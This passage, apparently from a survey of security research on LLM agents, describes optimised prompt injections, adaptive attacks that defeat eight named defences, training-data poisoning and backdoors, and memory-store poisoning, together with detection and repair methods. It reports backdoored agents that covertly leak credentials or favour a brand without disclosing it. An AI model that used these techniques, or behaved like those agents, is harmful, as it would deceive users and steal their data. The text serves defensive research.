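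Success is easier to measure in attacks on agents than in jailbreaks, because the researcher only has to check whether the agent made the intended tool call. Jailbreak researchers often count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The list of refusal phrases in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) includes "I'm sorry" and "illegal", but also "Hello!" and "OpenAI". Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 answers by hand and found that this method overstated success by 9% to 15%, depending on the model, partly because a model can answer off topic without refusing.

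The attacker's second difficulty is that the planted text has to work inside a prompt the attacker has never seen. A jailbreaker types the request and so knows most of the input. The author of the hotel paragraph doesn't know whether the visitor wants to compare prices, check the cancellation policy or translate the page. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, dealt with this by optimising one string *S* over a set of user requests *I*ₙ and documents *D*ₘ at once:

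minimise over *S*: Σₙ Σₘ *L*(*I*ₙ ⊕ *D*ₘ ⊕ *S*),

where *L* is again the loss on the attacker's target. They used GCG with one addition, called momentum: each step also takes into account the gradient from the step before, which makes the search steadier when it must satisfy several requests together.

Strings of 150 tokens, optimised on only five training examples, worked on many new inputs to Llama 2, including types of task absent from those examples. The strings made the model give a fixed malicious reply in 81% of cases. The success rate was 35% when the model had to give the attacker's message and then do the user's task, and 34% when it had to blend the two. These last two goals are closer to what someone attacking an agent wants, because the user is less likely to notice the attack.

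Handwritten injections scored zero in the same test, including the combined attack that had worked so well against GPT-4 in Liu, Jia and colleagues' experiments. The goals here were openly malicious, such as sending the user to a fraudulent website, whereas the earlier tests had asked for harmless language tasks. A perplexity filter can detect the optimised strings, as their inventors conceded.

The text must also reach the model intact and, ideally, attract no attention. An agent's software may shorten a page or have another model paraphrase it, and a hotel owner may delete a review that looks like random characters. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, hid the payload's meaning, though the text still looked unusual. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, considers this disguise the new part of the attack. The original, readable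 instruction tells the model to collect details from the user's conversation and send them out through the web address of an image. It is converted into a string that a person can't interpret but the model still follows.

The attack worked on Mistral's chatbot LeChat, which now restricts the images it displays. Promptfoo's *Agent Tool Misuse Attacks* also lists ChatGLM and agents built on Llama 3.1-70B as affected. Nothing in the string looks like an instruction to steal data, so somebody might paste it into a chatbot if a website presented it as a useful prompt. A perplexity filter would probably stop it, so it is better suited to deceiving people than to getting past automated filters.

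### Jailbreak optimisers against defended agents

Zhan and colleagues tested whether defences against injection would withstand an attacker who had studied them. They took 100 cases from InjecAgent. In half of them the attacker wanted the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and in the other half to find private data and send it away. They used two small agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and one on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model specially trained in tool use. The table lists the eight defences and the optimiser they chose for each.

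| Defence | How it works | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained detector | A small classifier flags tool results that contain an injection | GCG with two goals |
| Language-model detector | A language model answers whether the tool result contains an injection | GCG with two goals |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that is hard to predict | Zhu's AutoDAN |
| Warning | The prompt says to ignore commands in tool results | GCG |
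| Delimiters | Marks show where the tool result begins and ends | GCG |
| Repeated request | The user's request appears again after the tool result | GCG |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords the tool result before the agent reads it | GCG in two stages |
| Further training | The model learns from injections that it resisted | GCG |

To evade the detectors, the string had to trigger the tool call and also make the detector classify the text as harmless. If the agent and the detector split text into the same tokens, GCG minimised a weighted sum of the two losses. If they didn't, as with the trained detector, it alternated between the two goals. Paraphrasing normally destroys a string that depends on exact tokens, so the researchers first found a string that triggered the tool call, then found another that, when added to the text, caused the paraphrasing model to reproduce the first string and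 the payload unchanged.

Without any defence or optimisation, injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Defences lowered these rates, to as little as 12% for Vicuna. Optimised strings raised the rate above 50% for every defence tested on either agent. The trained detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% of those against the Llama agent.

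Attacks succeeded much more often when they were adapted to the defence. Against the perplexity filter on the Vicuna agent, an ordinary GCG string succeeded in 24% of cases and the readable AutoDAN text in 76%. Against paraphrasing on the Llama agent, the ordinary string succeeded in 8% of cases and the adapted attack in 54%. A developer who tested these defences only with standard GCG strings would have greatly overestimated them.

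The genetic AutoDAN did not work well here. Zhan and colleagues suspect that a short prompt has too little influence within the long text an agent reads, and that the genetic search would need a much longer prompt to have enough to vary.

The attacks that did work were also weaker on longer inputs. On 16 cases from AgentDojo, where inputs averaged 3,823 tokens compared with 1,033 in InjecAgent, GCG raised success against the undefended Llama agent from one case to nine. Against the language-model detector, it succeeded in five. The strings had little effect beyond the agent's next action. In the data-theft cases, they made agents much more likely to fetch the private data but had much less effect on whether they sent it.

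The attacker in these experiments had the weights of the agent and the detector, the full prompt, and about 30 minutes of computing for each string. The results are good evidence that none of the eight defences is sufficient on its own, but Zhan and colleagues did not test the defences in combination. The results are much weaker evidence of what someone who can only post a hotel review could do.

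### Searching with a language model

Attackers usually can't access a commercial agent's weights, so they can't compute gradients from them. Text optimised on an open model may also work against the agent, but this transfer is unreliable. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) notes that GCG's success can also depend heavily on the search's starting text. For these reasons, newer attacks often use a language model that either revises injections one at a time or is trained to write them.

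An attacker who sees only the agent's behaviour also lacks the detailed score that GCG uses, so a large part of the newer methods is designed to extract more information from failed attempts.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) sorts each attempt into one of four outcomes: success, partial success, detected or ignored. "Detected" means that the agent recognised the injection and refused to follow it, which ranks above "ignored" because the agent at least reacted to the text. A language model then rewrites the injection using the outcome, a short description of what happened and the record of earlier attempts. For example, if the agent refused because the text looked like a command, the next version might present it as an error-recovery step.

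The search starts with disguises collected from public attack contests. It first tries those that worked best on earlier targets, and occasionally writes a new one based on its failures. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the user's request or the system prompt but can see which tools the agent calls. The last assumption is generous to the attacker, unless they are testing the attack on their own account with the agent.

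The table gives attack success rates per test case for four models from 2026.

| Target model | AgentDojo, standard injections | AgentDojo, IterInject | InjecAgent, standard injections | InjecAgent, IterInject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |

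The gains on AgentDojo were modest, perhaps because the model revising the injections had only 8 billion parameters. On InjecAgent, where a different model did the revising, injections that had looked almost harmless worked after a few rewrites. Disguises and revision each achieved far less alone than together. In the direct-harm cases against Qwen, revision alone succeeded 18.3% of the time, disguises alone 24.2%, and the two combined 66.7%.

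Chen and colleagues also report success on 5 of 9 targets in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran it with MiniMax-M2.1, so the result concerns the software around the model, not Anthropic's models.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with less information, who knows neither the user's request nor which defence is in place and learns only how often an injection succeeds. Because a single success or failure gives little information, the method places each injection where the agent will read it while handling several different user requests, and counts the successes. This count is the black-box counterpart of the sum over requests in the universal attack. A language model reads the ranked list of earlier attempts, guesses what kind of defence is in place and writes the next candidate. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a detector built for injections,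 had blocked every standard attack, but AutoDojo's injections succeeded 28.0% of the time.

### Training a model to attack

A search starts almost from the beginning for each new target. Reinforcement learning instead trains an attacking model by adjusting its weights to favour outputs that earn a reward. Most of the computation happens during this training, and the model can then write an injection for a new case straight away. Ma and colleagues count RL-Hammer (2025) and PISmith (2026) among the attacks that work this way, and consider them more resource-intensive than their own. GPT-Red (2026) uses a trained attacker to supply material for training defences.

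Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, describe such an attacker. It receives a goal, the agent's visible actions so far and the text surrounding where it can write. It can inject several times within one task, so if the agent ignores an instruction on the first page, the attacker can write a different one for the second. It earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the goal, or 0.05 if the agent doesn't but the injections had the correct format.

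An untrained attacker would rarely succeed, so it would learn little from such a reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker to imitate successful attacks by two stronger models. They then trained the attacker and a defending agent against each other, mixing in older versions of both. In a test against an agent without this training, the resulting attacker succeeded more often (65.7%) than attackers from runs in which only one side trained against older opponents (58.2% and 63.1%). Training against varied opponents seems to have kept the attacker from specialising in the weaknesses of one.

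Their results also show that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. Against the untrained agent, standard templates succeeded in 13.1% of cases, and an attacker that revised its injections during the task succeeded in 41.3%. Training the agent against templates alone reduced the templates' success rate to 5.0%, but the adaptive attacker's only to 31.0%. The full training programme reduced the adaptive attacker's rate to 0.2%, although its weights stayed fixed in that test, so it was not trained to exploit the finished agent's weaknesses.

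### What injection borrows from jailbreaking

Prompt injection attacks use search methods taken almost unchanged from jailbreaking. Zhan and colleagues kept GCG's algorithm and replaced its target sentence. AutoDojo's developers place it in a family of attacks descended from PAIR, a 2023 jailbreak in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another. Improvements in automated jailbreaking are therefore likely to carry over to injection fairly quickly, and anyone testing an agent can use the same tools.

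An injection often calls for something the agent would do if its user asked, so it doesn't have to overcome a refusal to produce dangerous material. GCG aims at "Sure, here is" because the model would otherwise decline, whereas the hotel agent would forward a booking confirmation at its user's request. The closer the attacker's goal is to an ordinary request, the less the wording has to do to make the agent comply. IterInject's average success rate was 53.7% in AgentDojo's banking tasks and 36.4% in its workplace-chat tasks, compared with 17.3% in travel and 11.1% in office work. Chen and colleagues think this is because the attacker's goals in banking and chat look more like things a user would ask for. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user had told the agent to do whatever the content said than when the user had named a specific action.

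The remaining obstacle is the model's training to disregard instructions in tool results. It can be a serious one, since plain injections had little success against the Llama agent.

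## Backdoors planted in training and the injections that trigger them

An attacker who can influence a model's training can weaken its resistance to injected instructions in advance. A few hundred chosen examples can teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, or to obey any instruction that has the phrase before and after it. The attacker then only has to get the phrase into something the model reads, such as a hotel's web page.

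### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, taken mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, and often from people's ratings of its own answers. An attacker can poison either stage in much the same way:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger and a behaviour. For the hotel agent, the trigger might be the name of a hotel chain, and the behaviour might be to recommend that chain whatever it costs.
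2. The attacker writes examples that pair the two. In each one, the chain's name appears in some search results and the assistant recommends it without comparing prices.
3. The attacker gets the examples into the training data, for instance by publishing them as part of a free dataset.
4. The developer trains the model as usual.
5. The finished model compares hotels normally until the chain's name appears.

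Step 4 needs no help from the attacker. If *C* is the clean data and *P* the poisoned data, training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*), summed over every input *x* and answer *y* in *C* and *P*.

The two sets pair similar requests with different answers, so the model can predict both well only if its behaviour depends on the trigger. Good performance on *C* also hides the backdoor, because a developer's tests will probably resemble *C*.

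### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. One earlier study assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. That would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, although the largest models read more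 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

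Getting 250 documents into training data drawn from the public web is not hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but developers often buy it from outside contractors whom an attacker could infiltrate.

But producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and a more complicated one, such as stealing an email in the middle of a task, may need more examples. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers continued pretraining a different set of poisoned models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

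### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean training data creates a backdoor, although it would seem at worst to leave an existing one unchanged.

In the main experiment, researchers told the small open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

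Longer training doesn't explain this. A copy trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Every one contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could associate German with either. It tends to learn the association with the task, which makes up much more of the example, so the effect doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where there are no number lists. The clean examples show the same task without German, which makes the name a better predictor of German than the task.

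They put this into a simple regression model. Suppose there are *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the behaviour that the trigger then brings out is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to about 76%, while adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%. The last result matches the experiments, in which the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

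The effect also occurs when the poisoned answers show some of the behaviour. In another test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under a system prompt that told it only to satisfy the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When honest answers under an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%.

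These results are compatible with the finding that clean data made little difference to the gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document used for that backdoor had ordinary text before the trigger and gibberish after it, so it may already have supplied the contrast that clean data adds here.

Testing a suspect dataset by itself can therefore miss a backdoor. A developer might fine-tune a trial model on the data, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the data with good examples. Reading the data wouldn't help either if it consists of number lists. It is unclear how often this could happen in practice. Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, using poison they had built for the purpose. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

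### From universal jailbreaks to backdoored agents

Two papers from 2024 shaped the early debate about backdoors in chatbots. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human ratings used in fine-tuning so that a single trigger worked as a jailbreak for any harmful request. The attack needed a lot of poisoned data; Clarke and colleagues recount that it failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that a backdoor can survive later safety training and that larger models were more likely to keep theirs.

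Both backdoors affected only the text that a model wrote. An agent also reads tool results and takes actions, which gives an attacker more options. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested three of these options in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B models to act as agents, with poisoned examples among the training data.

The trigger can be in the user's request. When the user asked a backdoored shopping agent for sneakers, the agent added "Adidas" to its search and considered only that brand. The trigger can also be in an observation, meaning anything the agent receives from its surroundings. In that case the agent searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, it bought them without considering whether others were better. The table shows how often each backdoor worked across 100 test requests.

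| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger in the search results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

An agent without a backdoor happened to behave the same way on 9% of requests (top row). A trigger in the search results was harder to learn, but it interfered less with the agent's other work, probably because the agent's first steps did not change.

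A third kind of backdoor changes only the agent's intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to use one particular service for every translation. The translation was still correct, so the user had no reason to complain, but whoever ran the service could read the text. In the hotel example, the agent could send every price through an attacker's currency converter and still deliver an accurate comparison.

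A trigger in an observation, such as the hotel chain's name, reaches the agent in a tool result, just as a prompt injection does. Unlike an injection, the name contains no instruction for a filter to find, and the attacker may not have to plant it, since it already appears on thousands of pages. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary users would set off such a backdoor without knowing it, whereas the attacker usually triggers a chatbot backdoor.

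Later work has made triggers less conspicuous. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift from odd strings of characters to natural-sounding phrases, some written by other language models to get past detectors. A trigger can also be a date. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarises SilentCall, an attack from the same year in which an agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. The agent then makes a second tool call alongside the legitimate one, sending out the user's credentials. It made the extra call in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible reply. SilentCall's developers could still detect the attack by monitoring tool calls as the agent ran.

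### A trigger that makes injections work

The backdoors described so far have a fixed payload, so an attacker who trained an agent to favour one brand can't later use the same backdoor to steal an email. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, removed this limit by planting a backdoor that makes the model obey any instruction with the trigger on both sides.

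They took 100,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and poisoned 2% of them. If *s*₁ is the example's original instruction, *s*₂ a different one and *t* the trigger, each poisoned input had the form

*s*₁ ⊕ *t* ⊕ *s*₂ ⊕ *t* ⊕ *s*₁,

where ⊕ again means joining texts end to end. The answer responded only to *s*₂. The second copy of *s*₁ teaches the model to ignore the original instruction even when it comes last. All the inserted instructions were harmless, so somebody checking the data for dangerous content would find none. The trigger was a short, ordinary greeting in a fixed format.

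The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on this data. They then trained each model further with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore instructions in the data it is given. This simulates a developer who unknowingly starts from poisoned data and then tries to protect the model against injection.

In the phishing task, the model had to answer a question using a retrieved passage that also contained an instruction to output a phishing address. The table gives the share of 500 test cases in which the answer contained the address. "Ordinary" refers to the combined handwritten attack that Liu, Jia and colleagues formalised.

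| Model | Injection | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Triggered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 52.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Triggered | 100.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 39.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Triggered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% |

SecAlign kept the success rate of all five ordinary attacks in the study to 0.4% or less, but the injection containing the backdoor trigger succeeded about 98% of the time. Three defences that only change the prompt, such as repeating the user's instruction after the data, had no effect on this injection.

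When the injected instruction asked for an advertisement instead, the triggered attack succeeded every time except against SecAlign on Mistral, where its success rate was 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of SecAlign's training examples may have resembled the advertisement instructions. On 160 simple questions unrelated to phishing or advertising, the triggered attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against both StruQ and SecAlign, so the models had learned the general rule.

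The attack was weaker when it conflicted with the developer's instructions. In 208 cases, the system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it. Triggered injections extracted the password in 74% to 89% of cases after StruQ and 59% to 63% after SecAlign. For Mistral with SecAlign, ordinary injections already succeeded in 51% to 56% of cases, so the trigger added little.

The backdoor doesn't necessarily also work as a jailbreak. The researchers tested two models, once each, with a triggered instruction to insult the user. Qwen complied and Llama 3 refused. The researchers suspect that Llama 3 had some safety training before they received it and that the backdoor left this intact.

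The planted rule would also be somewhat conspicuous in use, because the models almost never answered the user's own question when a triggered instruction was present. The hotel attack works best if the user still gets the comparison. An attacker could presumably train the model to follow the injected instruction and still answer the user, but this experiment didn't include such training. It also didn't include agents. The models gave single answers to questions about a passage, so the results don't show how the backdoor would behave over a long series of tool calls.

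On the phishing task with Qwen, poisoning 0.5% of the dataset (500 examples) worked as well as poisoning 2%. At 0.1% (100 examples), the success rate fell to about 70% with no defence and to about 7% after StruQ. Souly and colleagues also saw failure at 100 documents and success at 250, but the experiments differ too much for this similarity to be strong evidence. Chen and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of poisoned examples or their share mattered.

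This attack requires access to the training data first and to a web page much later. Chen and colleagues say an attacker could get poisoned examples into the training data by publishing them within a large, useful dataset on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, or by taking a job labelling data. The models they tested had at most about 8 billion parameters, and they say they lacked the resources to test larger ones.

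### Filtering data, searching for triggers and repairing models

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, the finished model, or the model's behaviour during use. Chen and colleagues tried two perplexity filters on their training data. One removes the examples that a language model finds hardest to predict. It would have removed clean examples first, because the repeated instruction made the poisoned ones unusually predictable. Under Llama 3, the poisoned examples had an average perplexity of 1.93, against 2.96 for clean ones. The other filter deletes a suspected trigger and checks whether perplexity falls sharply, but the average for poisoned examples fell only from 1.93 to 1.90.

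This outcome is stronger evidence about perplexity filters than about filtering in general. The poisoned examples have a regular and unusual format, with the same instruction repeated before and after another one, so a filter that searched for duplicated text might well catch them. An attacker who expected such a filter would have to change the format.

Fine-mixing is meant to repair the model after training. It keeps some of the suspect model's weights, replaces the rest with the corresponding weights from the original pretrained model, and fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. The table shows how often triggered injections still succeeded afterwards.

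| Model | Phishing | Advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.2% |

A developer who tested a Llama model only on the phishing task would conclude that the backdoor was gone. Fine-mixing also requires a clean earlier version of the model, so it offers no protection if the attacker poisoned the pretraining data.

Another approach is to search the model for its trigger. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, from 2026, samples text from a suspect model, which may reproduce parts of the poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner mainly targets fixed triggers,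 like Chen and colleagues' greeting, and can miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. Its test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it.

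A search for a backdoor's trigger may not need to find the exact one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it examined. But this probably depends on how the attacker trained the model. Similar-looking triggers mostly failed to set off the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and an attacker can make a backdoor more specific to its trigger by adding training examples in which the model behaves normally when only part of the trigger appears.

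A defender can also detect a backdoor as it activates, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that read the internal activity of models built like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The probes ranked a case in which the model was about to misbehave above a normal one more than 99% of the time. An attacker who knew about the probes might train a backdoor to avoid them, and the signal could differ in another family of models.

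Detecting a backdoor's trigger and disabling the behaviour it causes are separate problems. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing other features stopped it. To test recognition and behaviour separately, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses backdoored agents that output a set phrase when they recognise the trigger, then carry out the attack. If a repaired agent outputs the phrase but no longer attacks, the repair has stopped the action, but the agent still recognises the trigger.

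Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but other attempts have had more success than *Sleeper Agents* alone would suggest. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its internal activity, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown.

Agents are harder to check than chatbots because they produce much more text. Yang and colleagues tested an existing backdoor detector on their shopping agents, set to raise false alarms on 5% of normal cases. It missed at least 95% of the cases where the backdoor was triggered. Even when they specified which step to examine, it missed 83% to 91% of cases with the trigger in the request and every case with the trigger in the search results. They think it failed because the telltale part is a short phrase within a long passage of reasoning.

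### Poisoned memory and retrieval stores

If a model's weights are clean, none of these methods would detect malicious text planted in an agent's memory. Many agents save notes about past tasks or search a collection of documents for background. The software converts the user's request into an embedding, finds the stored entries with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can write to the store can plant a malicious entry that persists, as a backdoor does, but it reaches the model as text, like an injection, and can be removed by deleting the entry.

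*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) combined a poisoned store with a trigger. The attacker adds a few entries to the store, each pairing an ordinary request that contains the trigger with an example of the agent responding with a harmful action. For a driving agent, the action was a sudden stop. When a later request contains the trigger, the software retrieves these entries and the model imitates them. For requests without the trigger, the software retrieves normal entries.

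The difficult part is making sure that the software retrieves the poison when, and only when, the trigger is present. AgentPoison searches for a trigger *t* that moves every request into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. If *E*(*q* ⊕ *t*) is the embedding of request *q* with the trigger, *c*ₙ are the centres of the clusters formed by ordinary entries, and *Ē* is the average embedding of all triggered requests, the search minimises

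−mean ‖*E*(*q* ⊕ *t*) − *c*ₙ‖ + λ · mean ‖*E*(*q* ⊕ *t*) − *Ē*‖.

The first term pushes triggered requests away from ordinary ones, the second pulls the triggered requests closer together, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The trigger must also lead to the harmful action and leave the request reading naturally. Like GCG, the search uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap.

The researchers tested agents for driving, question answering and managing health records. They added 20 entries to the driving agent's store of about 23,000, 4 to the question-answering agent's store of 10,000 passages, and 2 to the health-records agent's store of about 700. On average, all the retrieved entries were poisoned in 81% of requests containing the trigger, and the attack achieved its final effect in 63%. The abstract reports a success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather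 than the rate for the final effect.

Even the 63% may include failures that the attack did not cause. The Llama-based question-answering agent took the attacker's chosen action in only about 22% of the cases where it retrieved the poison, but the bad outcome occurred in about 72% of all cases. Without any attack, this agent answered only about half the questions correctly.

GCG was much less effective than AgentPoison at getting the poison retrieved, succeeding 12% to 32% of the time against the driving agent. A perplexity filter reduced GCG's final success rate against one version of that agent to 4.6%, while AgentPoison still succeeded in 47.2% of cases. When another model rephrased the request, AgentPoison still succeeded in 50.0% of cases.

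The attack is seriously limited in practice because the trigger has to be in the user's request. An outsider who can edit the store usually can't choose what the victim types, so the attacker must be the user, tamper with the request in transit, or persuade people to include the trigger. Searching for a trigger also requires white-box access to the embedding model, although the resulting triggers often worked with other embedding models.

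Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, tested a weaker attacker, who knew nothing about how the memory store worked and could affect it only through injections that the agent saved after a task. Averaged over 13 models released in 2024 or earlier, this memory attack got the agent to use the attacker's tool in only 7.9% of tasks, compared with 27.6% for ordinary indirect injections. The gap between this result and AgentPoison's suggests that much of the difficulty is in getting the agent to retrieve the right entry.

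The benchmark also included a backdoor made entirely of text. The attacker, perhaps posing as an expert in writing prompts, adds worked examples to the agent's system prompt in which a trigger leads to an extra, harmful step. The attack succeeded in 42.1% of tasks on average, and rates ranged from 4.8% for Mixtral-8x7B to 100% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues designed it to exploit a model's ability to generalise from a few examples, which is also what makes such prompts useful.

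Agents have since gained more complex memories, which summarise, link and rewrite what they store. In *BackdoorAgent* (2026), triggers persisted through the workflow of an agent built on a GPT model in 78% of attacks on memory, 60% of attacks through tools and 44% of attacks on planning. These figures measure how often the trigger persisted in the workflow, so they aren't comparable with the success rates in *Agent Security Bench*.

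*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests how a single injection affects later tasks through such memories. The attacker only adds text to one tool result. The agent then works through a series of further tasks, each with a fresh context, so the injection can affect them only through memory. The benchmark has 155 of these series and five memory systems, all of which were susceptible, though to very different degrees. When a language model revised the injections using feedback from trial runs, attack success rose by between roughly 2% and 31%, depending on the system.

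This attack needs no special trigger. Suppose the planted hotel review states that the user likes to have every booking confirmation copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one confirmation, but an agent with memory might record the statement as the user's preference and retrieve it for every later trip. By then, nothing in the agent's input may show that the preference came from a stranger's review.

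Deleting the original poisoned entry may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the software keeps retrieving that entry, from propagation, in which the agent acts on it and then saves a record of what it did that also contains the payload. The agent may retrieve this new record even after someone has deleted the original.

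## Why attacks follow agents from page text to screenshots

An injection can work only if it reaches the model. The hotel review could enter an agent's memory because the software had passed the page's text to the model. An agent that received a screenshot would also have seen the review, but not a payload hidden in the page's code. Attackers therefore have to tailor their injections to how the target agent observes pages, which developers have changed several times.

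In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) called attacks based on HTML, the code of a web page, "not realistic in the long term" because agents might gradually shift to screenshots. They were right about hidden code, which a screenshot doesn't contain. But visible text reaches agents that read screenshots as well as those that read HTML, and many agents still work mainly with text.

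### What agents receive

The earliest web agents were language models with a search tool. The software fetched a page or passage, removed the formatting and gave the model plain text. That was enough to answer questions but not to book a room, because the model couldn't tell where the form was.

Later agents received the page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page. It contains the visible text, buttons, links and form fields, so the model can name the element to click. It also contains a lot that people never see, such as programmers' comments and attributes (short pieces of information attached to an element). *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) notes that HTML is noisier than the page a person sees and carries less information for its length.

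The accessibility tree is a shorter alternative. Browsers and operating systems build it for screen readers, programs that read interfaces aloud to blind users. It lists each element's role and name, for instance a button called "Reserve". A picture's name is usually its alt text, a description that the page's author supplies.

Once models could interpret images, developers began giving them screenshots. At first the models were poor at locating things on a screen, so the software drew a numbered label on each clickable element and the model chose an element by its number. Researchers call this set-of-mark prompting. The software usually supplied the accessibility tree as well.

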